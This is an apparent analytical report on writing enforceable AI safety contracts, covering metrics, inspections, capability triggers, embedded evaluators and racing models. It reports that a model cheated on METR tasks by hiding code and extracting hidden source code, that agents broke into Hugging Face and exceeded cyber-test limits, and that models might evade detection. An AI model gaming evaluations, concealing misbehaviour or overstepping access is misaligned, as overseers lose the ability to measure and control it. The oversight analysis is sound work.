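A regulator that lets a lab grow only when its safety results are good needs someone to check the results. The payments and deadlines in earlier sections also work only if someone can check whether their terms have been met. A contract can measure inputs (money, staff or a share of compute), outputs (test results, published methods or safety cases) or outcomes (incidents). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

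### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Auditors can check a lab's spending and payroll, but they need a rule for deciding which work counts as safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If a contract required that sum without defining safety, a lab could reach it by relabelling work it had planned anyway, such as making its chatbot more polite. Requiring a share of compute could lead to the same dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, claimed the company had not kept its 20 percent compute pledge.

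Spending is a poor guide to protection when nobody knows how much safety it buys. But contracting for inputs lets the work adapt to dangers nobody could foresee. A contract for 50 researchers doesn't have to state what they will study in the third year, so they can turn to whatever problem appears, which a contract for a particular monitor doesn't allow.

Outputs are closer to what the principal wants, and outsiders can check them if they can run the tests themselves. But a lab can still train its model for the test or change the system afterward. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't test the final version properly enough to confirm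 this. A contract that paid for "passing AISI's tests" would have had to specify which version counted.

Some tests are also too weak to base a payment on. Tests for scheming, for example, try to find out whether a model secretly works against its developers. In July 2025 AISI criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model is capable of. Both points may be right, but the results depend so heavily on how hard the tester looks that a lab could easily improve them by testing less thoroughly.

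Incidents are closest to the harm itself, but a contract can count only those that someone notices and reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Lawyers could argue at length about which incidents to count. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose, so a contract would have to state whether incidents in such tests count against the lab.

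A fine for every incident also gives the lab a reason to monitor its models less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models, misbehaving through its monitoring and had shared the incidents. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A principal that paid for fewer incidents could therefore be rewarding better concealment.

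It would be safer to fine the lab only for incidents that it failed to report. If outsiders eventually discover one hidden incident in five, and reporting an incident costs the lab $2 million in bad publicity, the fine has to be at least $10 million. Even honest reports come late, though, because they describe the models a lab already has, and a catastrophe may be the first incident of its kind.

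### How measured work crowds out the rest

Good measures exist for only part of safety work, and rewarding only that part can make things worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers spend more time on what the test covers and less on untested qualities such as curiosity and clear thinking.

In their model, an agent divides its effort between tasks. Suppose the principal can measure one task but not the other, and the agent does some of both without a bonus because it finds some of the work worthwhile. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

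b = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best bonus is smaller still.

Suppose a researcher's month spent on an agreed list of tests is worth $100,000 to a funder, and a month spent looking for unknown failures is worth $150,000. If each extra month on the list takes a third of a month from the search, the best bonus is $50,000. If it takes two thirds of a month, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests are valuable and easy to count.

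This argument assumes that the lab does some of the unmeasured work unpaid. If the lab would never look for unknown failures, a bonus for the listed tests doesn't displace that work, and the funder may as well pay it. A funder should therefore find out how much of this work the lab already does before offering a large bonus for test results.

Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A funder could pay one team at a lab for each completed test and give another a fixed grant to look for unknown failures. This works only if the lab can't move people from the grant work to the tests without the funder noticing.

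### Random inspections

A principal can also inspect the work instead of relying on its results. Fallah and Jordan add random inspections to their model of a lab that can skip a costly safety step. An inspection shows whether the lab took the step, and a lab that skipped it gets nothing. For a job of fixed size, the lab takes the step if

T × [1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)] ≥ κ,

where T is its expected pay, κ the cost of the step, α the chance that skipping it causes visible harm and β the chance of an inspection. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a lab loses its pay if it skips the step.

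If the step costs 10 and the chance of harm is one in a thousand, then without inspections the lab needs expected pay of 10,000 to take the step. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, it needs only about 99. Nearly all of the lab's incentive then comes from the inspections, so the rarity of the harm hardly affects the pay required.

Inspections cost money too, so the principal has to balance them against pay. Fallah and Jordan prove that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses no more of them than before and pays the lab at least as large a share of the reward. The lab's share also never falls when the safety step becomes more expensive. A numerical example in the paper shows that the principal may inspect less in that case, even though the lab has more to gain by cheating.

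A funder may do best to inspect less when a safety step costs the lab more. Suppose a lab can build a basic monitor worth $10 million to a funder at no extra cost, or a better one worth $18 million for $4 million of extra effort. The funder pays a share of the monitor's value, and an inspection costs $1 million. The lab could skip a safety step, and the resulting harm is too rare to affect its choice. If the step costs $250,000, the funder does best to buy the basic monitor for $500,000 and inspect half the time. If the step costs $360,000, it does best to pay $9 million for the better monitor and inspect only about 7 percent of the time. The larger payment gets the lab to build the better monitor and gives it more to lose by skipping the step, so the funder can inspect less often.

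When there are more labs than inspectors, the principal also has to choose which ones to inspect. In Fallah and Jordan's case study, the labs differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the principal may leave many of the expensive ones uninspected. A lab can therefore benefit from making itself hard to inspect. To prevent this, a contract should fix the inspectors' access at signing, before the lab has built its systems.

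In the model, inspections always reveal the truth. If an inspector recognised a skipped step only half the time, a 10 percent chance of inspection would deter the lab only as much as a 5 percent chance does in the model, and the pay needed in the first example would rise from 99 to about 196. AISI's difficulty with GPT-5.5 suggests that real inspections can be far from fully reliable.

### Tests that a useless method can pass

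Even an honest test sometimes gives the wrong answer. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* analyses how such errors affect pay in companies that test product changes. An employee who knows more than the company about a change decides whether to run a costly test, and the company launches the change if the score is high enough. Companies typically set the threshold so that a change with no effect passes 2.5 or 0.5 percent of the time.

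The same problem would affect a prize for safety methods. Suppose each submission costs a lab $10,000, and a funder pays $1 million for any method that passes a test at the 2.5 percent level. A useless method would earn $25,000 on average, so the lab would profit on average by submitting it. A lab that submitted 150 useless methods would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one passing, if the results were independent. Some of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cheated in much the same way.

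A smaller prize removes the incentive to submit useless methods. In the product-testing model, the best pure bonus equals the employee's cost of testing divided by the chance that a change only just worth testing will pass. If testing costs $10,000 and that chance is 20 percent, the funder should offer $50,000. A useless method then earns $1,250 on average, far less than the $10,000 it costs to submit. When the default is that a change has no effect, the paper proves that this bonus gives the company a better worst-case guarantee than any contract that also gives the employee a share of the change's long-run value.

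Alternatively, the contract can share long-run value. If an employee bears 30 percent of the cost of testing and gets 30 percent of the long-run gains and losses, the employee will run a test exactly when it is worth running. Limited liability can distort this incentive. Suppose a safety method that passes its test is equally likely to prevent $10 million of harm or to cause $12 million, perhaps by creating false confidence in a dangerous model. A lab with a 30 percent share would lose $300,000 on average by submitting the method, so it wouldn't submit it. If the lab can't lose more than $1 million, it would instead gain $1 million on average, before the cost of the test.

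In safety research, the long-run value may also be impossible to observe, because nobody sees the catastrophes that a method prevented. The funder can then use only the bonus, which depends on knowing roughly how good the submitted methods are likely to be. If the company in the model knows little about this, no mix of bonus and value share guarantees it a positive fraction of the possible gain in every case. It can get a guarantee only for projects well above the break-even point, and the best contract for those combines a bonus with a value share.

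### How much depends on a scoring rule

A principal could avoid paying too early by making safety work due when AI reaches a certain capability. One candidate measure is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that this measure would be hard to use.

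The model often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. Suppose a contract made a $10 million safety programme fall due at a time horizon of 40 hours, a full working week:

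| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) | Is the programme due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 | – | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by the standard rule, the model is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others.

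Because cheating lowers a model's score under the standard rule, a lab that wants to stay below the trigger could benefit from a model that cheats more. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so a lab could also influence the score by changing either. A contract would therefore have to fix the tasks, the prompts and the treatment of cheating in advance. Even then, a model may become too capable for the tasks to measure, since the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond the range in which METR trusts the tasks.

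The contract must also state what happens when the result is unclear. In the running example, early work is the best choice once the chance of danger exceeds about 45 percent. A measurement that leaves a 50 percent chance of danger should therefore trigger the work, although a lab's lawyers would probably argue that the measurement had proved nothing.

METR could not have acted as an arbiter under the terms it had in June, because they gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

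### The clause that ended with AGI

The best-known capability trigger in an AI contract concerned money and technology rights. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

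That definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a very popular product that falls well short of AGI. The test also depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned, so the companies could still disagree about whether it had been met.

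In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products no longer ended with AGI, but ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI.

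The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, because OpenAI stood to gain by making one. A safety contract has the opposite problem, because a lab that must pay for safety work or slow down after a declaration will want to stay silent. A panel that can only review the lab's own declarations will then have nothing to review, so the arbiter of a safety contract needs the power to open an investigation itself.

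In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive but still runs through 2032. Willison concludes from the new wording that the AGI clause is dead, which seems right from the published terms, though the full contract isn't public. Two companies with plenty of money and good lawyers tried to make payments depend on a capability, and after seven years they chose fixed dates.

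### Evaluators inside the labs

An arbiter who works inside a lab could see much more than one who tests a finished model. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

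On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

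Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

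Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, which Accenture owns, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but its access was still under discussion in October. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

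OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but on narrower terms. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within that run.
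- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to.

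Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a contract, this gap matters more than the restrictions on publishing. An arbiter can rule "met" or "not met" without revealing secrets, but only if its job includes checking the lab's promises.

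METR reports that two outside experts, one from its own staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A funder could pay a lab to fix such weaknesses and then pay the same people to attack the system again. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Lab, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. A contract signed before then has to provide for its own checks.

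### Terms that a court could enforce today

The safest terms concern things that both sides can count and date. A court could tell whether a lab paid an agreed sum, assigned 50 named researchers full time to a listed programme or gave evaluators their accounts and access to logs by 1 March. It could also enforce a duty to report a defined type of incident within a week of discovering it. A lab could meet all of these terms and still do poor research, so the contract also needs to provide for inspections and cut the lab's pay if an inspector finds the researchers working on something else.

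A payment for test results is enforceable if the contract names the tester and specifies the model version, the number of attempts and how cheating will be handled. The tester must also be able to check the system that the lab deploys. These terms suit faults that researchers can already describe, and the payments should be modest so that the lab keeps looking for other faults.

A capability trigger or a payment for safety work that proves unnecessary needs a panel whose verdict both sides agree to accept, because no existing measurement is reliable enough to settle either question alone. The contract should also set a date on which the work falls due even if the panel has not ruled, like the 2030 limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods.

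A promise to make models "adequately safe" or to halve the risk of catastrophe is unenforceable, because nobody can measure either. A promise to spend a share of compute on safety research is also unenforceable until the two sides agree which jobs count. A funder that wants open-ended research can pay for it year by year and stop when it no longer trusts the lab's work.

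## Will both sides keep the agreement?

Even a legally enforceable contract may not last. Safety work for capabilities nobody can foresee may be due years after signing, and by then the lab, the principal or both may want a different deal.

### When the promised work becomes too expensive

Suppose a lab promises to give one month of its computing cluster to safety tests in 2029. When it signs, the month is worth $10 million to the lab, and the contract sets a penalty of $15 million for refusing. By 2029 customers would pay $40 million for the same month, so the lab pays the penalty and skips the tests.

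A lab that promised a month of compute for safety tests might choose to pay the penalty instead of providing it. This would do little damage if the penalty matched the harm the tests could have prevented, but nobody knows that figure when the contract is signed. Setting an enormous penalty may not work either, because American courts generally refuse to enforce one that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. It would be better to set the penalty at the price of the compute on the due date plus the cost of arranging a substitute. Refusing would then cost the lab slightly more than complying, and the principal could use the money to rent a month of compute elsewhere.

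### Hold-up

The principal can also break its word by offering less than it promised once a lab has built a safety tool that nobody else will buy. The designers of the vaccine commitment worried about this problem, which is known as hold-up.

Writing down a price may not ensure that both sides keep the agreement, as Oliver Hart and John Moore explained in 1988. In their model, a court can see whether the seller delivered, but if there was no delivery, it can't tell which side was to blame. So the contract can only set one price for delivery and another for no delivery. The two sides can also rewrite the contract whenever both agree.

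Suppose a government values a monitor at $20 million and agrees to pay $12 million on delivery and nothing otherwise. Adapting the monitor to the latest models will cost the lab either $8 million or $14 million, with equal probability. If it costs $14 million, the lab won't deliver for $12 million. The government can't prove that the lab is at fault, so it raises the price to $14 million, just enough to cover the lab's cost.

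Suppose early research costing $1.5 million would lower the cost of adaptation by $2 million, whether adaptation turns out to be cheap or expensive. The research is worth doing, but the lab keeps the saving only if adaptation is cheap. If it's expensive, the cost falls from $14 million to $12 million and the renegotiated price falls too. The lab therefore expects to keep only $1 million of the saving, which is less than the research costs, so it skips the research.

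In this example, a price of 16 would always cover the lab's cost and never exceed the monitor's value, so neither side would have a reason to reopen the contract, and the lab would keep the whole saving. But to choose such a price, the two sides have to know the range of possible costs and values, which is hard when the monitor is for models that don't exist yet.

### A deadline that everyone expects to move

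Penalties have a similar weakness. In the running example, the safety work costs $10 million and there is an even chance of danger. Suppose the lab pays nothing for harm, but the regulator will order it to do the work if danger appears. Waiting then costs the lab $5 million on average, so a $6 million fine for missing an early deadline is enough to make it do the work early.

If the lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator will waive the fine, however, the expected fine is only $3 million. Waiting costs the lab $8 million in total, and it waits. In general, the fine has to exceed

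5/(1 − w),

where w is the chance of a waiver. That is $10 million if a waiver is as likely as not, and $50 million if its chance is 90 percent.

The regulator will often have good reasons to waive the fine for a missed deadline. If capabilities prove harmless, the fine would punish the lab for skipping work that nobody needed. If they prove dangerous, the regulator wants the lab to spend its money on late work and may need the lab's goodwill. In both cases the deadline has passed, so collecting the fine can't get the work done on time. A larger fine may only make the regulator more tempted to waive it. A lab that expects a waiver can ignore the deadline from the start.

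Some labs may also become too important to stop. If hospitals and ministries depend on a lab's models, suspending its licence might cost the public $50 million and prevent only $12 million in expected harm. The regulator would then back down, and a lab that expects this has a reason to win such customers before the deadline. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids the problem because their regulator never wants to change it, but that is usually not true of a deadline for safety work.

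### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the four-year pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. The pledge covered only compute that the company had already secured. In the same post, OpenAI announced a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It described the team as its chief basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the work said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. Its compute came from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the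 fourth year.

After Leike's departure, Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differed from the original pledge because "safety efforts" can include ordinary work on today's products.

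OpenAI may not have broken the original promise by then, since the four years end in July 2027. Under the promise's wording, a lab could also save money by leaving most of the work until the end. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for labs in general, a fifth of its July 2023 compute would be 5 percent of the total after one year and about 0.3 percent after three.

Nobody outside OpenAI had a clear right to demand the figures, and the company could restate its promise in its own words. If the promise had been a contract, the other party could at least have asked a court to decide what the 20 percent meant.

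### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its safeguards fell behind. Under the policy, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one of the thresholds.

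Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic no longer commits to stopping if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and instead publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and that no single company could meet some of the requirements for stronger models.

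Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The new condition also means the promise doesn't apply in a close race, when a lab is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic made the change openly and had always been free to make it. A contract would have required it to get the other party's consent or pay damages. For a principal, this case is more worrying than OpenAI's, because clearer wording would not have prevented the change. Anthropic made it mainly because of its rivals, and it would have faced the same rivals under a contract.

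### Signing alone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

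In the same model, a firm has a reason to sign first, because if it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). A firm may also benefit from supporting regulation, because common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint would achieve. It models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. It uses the scenario from Gan's earlier papers, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and a lab that slows down loses ground to the others. A racing lab therefore delays another month only if doing so removes 33 times as much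 hazard as would justify the same delay under a rule binding all three labs.

If one lab cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. This still lowers the chance of catastrophe substantially, from 75 to 57 percent. If all three labs accept the same limit, the chance falls to 6 percent. But by Gan's formulas, a lab that pauses alone reduces its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in a hundred.

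These figures depend on an assumed strength of competition, which Gan chose so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the factor of 33 falls to about 7. Rivals may also respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins.

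In Gan's model, contracts that cover only safety work also lead labs to do more capability research. If all three labs have to raise their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent because speed is now less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also had a common limit on capability research. The White House accord of September 2026 likewise leaves labs free to choose their speed.

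### When rivals slow down without a contract

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking labs would hold back on their own. Each lab can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the labs' top speed. Whenever the more advanced lab is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance per year of a disaster that ends both labs' profits. At full speed, a lab's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's profit at rate β.

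In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the labs can't sustain a safe pace, because even a race between them earns more.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable. Each lab prefers the safe pace but won't slow down if it expects the other to race.
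- If λ is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a lab gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Suppose a lab's own progress raises its profit by 100 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 60 percent, and safety advances at half of top speed. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of 20 and 50 percent a year. If profits responded only a tenth as strongly, the cutoffs would be 2 and 5 percent. Labs in a fast-growing market will therefore restrain themselves only when the danger is much higher.

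In the middle range, both labs can be kept at the safe pace by knowing that if one cheats, the other will race. This works only if the other lab finds out soon enough. In the example, with a disaster rate of 25 percent a year and a discount rate of 50 percent, the labs no longer keep to the safe pace if one can hide its progress for more than about seven months. Evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the time a lab can hide its progress, provided they can tell the rival what they find.

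Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, because racing then brings less extra growth. In the example, if safety advanced at 80 percent of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 8 and 20 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to better safety by racing faster. Part of the difference is probably that Fudenberg and Koh's labs can watch each other and react, while Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it.

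In Tan's model, each rival chooses when to make a single irreversible deployment. Greater danger widens the gap between what the rivals do and what would be best for society, without making them more restrained. Labs are therefore more likely to sign a contract while they can still slow down and respond to each other.

Fudenberg and Koh's results are theorems about two firms that cannot speed up safety research. Restraint also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and if safety is too far behind, the leader races forever.

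### Paying one competitor

A funder who supports one lab also affects the others. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competing labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's odds of avoiding disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the compute it spends on safety and p is its performance, which grows with the compute spent on performance raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe, and A is the productivity of safety spending.

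Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab spends four times as much on both safety and capabilities. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster rise from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they fall to about 6 to 1, because the extra safety work doesn't keep up with the added difficulty of making the system safe. Cheaper compute for everyone can therefore reduce safety.

A large enough subsidy to a single lab makes disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The lab's rivals can no longer compete, so it is free to be careful. But a moderate subsidy to a lab that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often lowers safety, partly because the rivals take less care to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but didn't prove them. The result for large subsidies also depends on the lab having no other reason to hurry once it has no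 serious rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that the effect of extra resources on risk depends on the number of firms, and that more resources can make the race safer when there are only a few. A funder should therefore pay for work that the lab can't easily swap for capability research, or offer the same terms to all the leading labs.

### A clause that waits for everyone to sign

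A windfall clause commits a lab to give away much of its profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies whether competing labs would accept one. In the paper's model, a lab can cut back on safety to improve its chance of winning the race to build transformative AI. The clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so no lab is bound alone.

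If the winner has to give everything away, winning is hardly better than losing, and nobody has a reason to cut corners. With two labs and the paper's standard settings, the formulas give a 23 percent chance of disaster without the clause and none with it. Both labs would sign as long as they consider giving the whole prize to charity no more than about 42 percent as bad as a disaster. Labs are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five labs, the chance of disaster without the clause is 45 percent, and the labs would sign even if they considered the donation 67 percent as bad as a disaster.

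Bova and colleagues conclude that labs would rarely want to withdraw once they knew who was ahead, which seems too optimistic about the leader. Suppose each of two labs considers the full donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the leader would be better off without the clause in about 72 percent of cases. Usually its lead would be so large that it would be fully safe anyway, but in 16 percent of cases its withdrawal would bring back some risk of disaster.

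Renegotiation can also be harmless. A leader that would be only 50 percent safe without the clause prefers to keep it, but would rather pledge 62.5 percent of the prize than all of it. In the model, the smaller pledge still guarantees full safety. A clause could specify such reductions in advance if an arbiter could measure each lab's lead.

### Making promises harder to undo

In escrow, an independent agent holds the money and releases it when an agreed event occurs. A funder that has paid into escrow can't keep the money after the lab has done the work. But the agent is no better than a court at telling who is to blame for a failed delivery, so Hart and Moore's problem remains. If the lab and the funder both ask the agent to return the money to the funder, the agent usually will.

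Such waivers are harder to get if a third party receives the money. In the deadline example, the lab could deposit the $6 million fine in advance, as with the bonds discussed earlier, and an independent research institute would receive it if the lab missed the date. A regulator loses little by waiving a fine, but the institute would lose $6 million, so the lab would have to pay the institute about that much to drop its claim. However, the promised work might become pointless, and the lab would still have to do it. The contract could let an arbiter substitute other safety work of equal cost, but not cancel the obligation.

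Outsiders can also enforce agreements by controlling access to something labs want. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* proposes an intermediary that arranges for labs to share compute and data. The intermediary charges a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress, and bars labs from later deals if they cheat. If cheating earns a lab $50 million once and exclusion costs it $20 million a year, the lab stays honest only if it expects at least two and a half more years of deals. Exclusion therefore works best when the race is far from over, because a lab that thinks it is about to win has little to lose.

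A contract can also make a lab's duties depend on what its rivals do. A clause that takes effect only when all the leading labs have signed protects each lab from being bound alone, but it also gives each one a veto. A clause that releases a lab if a rival speeds up is easier to sign, but it gives the lab a reason to exaggerate what the rival is doing, so an arbiter with access to both labs should decide whether the clause applies. Competition law may complicate any agreement between labs on the speed of development, as Gan notes, so a government might have to be the other party.

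The release should cover only the duties that slow the lab down. If a rival breaks its promise to pause, the lab may need to resume training. But the lab's safeguards still lower the risk from its own models, so it should have to finish its tests and keep its monitors running.

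## How do existing agreements compare?

No AI lab appears to have signed the kind of safety contract that these models support. The closest existing arrangements are a foundation's grant, a government research fund, an agreement with two state attorneys general, a voluntary accord and a European law.

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to be paid in equal parts over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but the foundation proposed general support, not tied to any project, as part of a partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

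The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership because it found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It thought working closely with a leading lab would do more to help it respond to many possible situations than funding any particular line of research.

In effect, the foundation bought a say in decisions rather than safety work. A director can vote on a danger nobody foresaw when the grant began, and see information the lab doesn't publish. But one director can be outvoted. Directors also owe duties to the organisation they serve and usually have to keep its secrets, so the foundation couldn't use the seat to carry out an ordinary inspection.

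The grant gave OpenAI little financial reason to change. The foundation planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was moving it in that direction. A court couldn't settle these questions, but the foundation could still use them to decide whether to renew. The threat of not renewing was weak because OpenAI had other sources of money and could manage without the grant. Those other sources were also part of why the foundation was comfortable with the grant's size.

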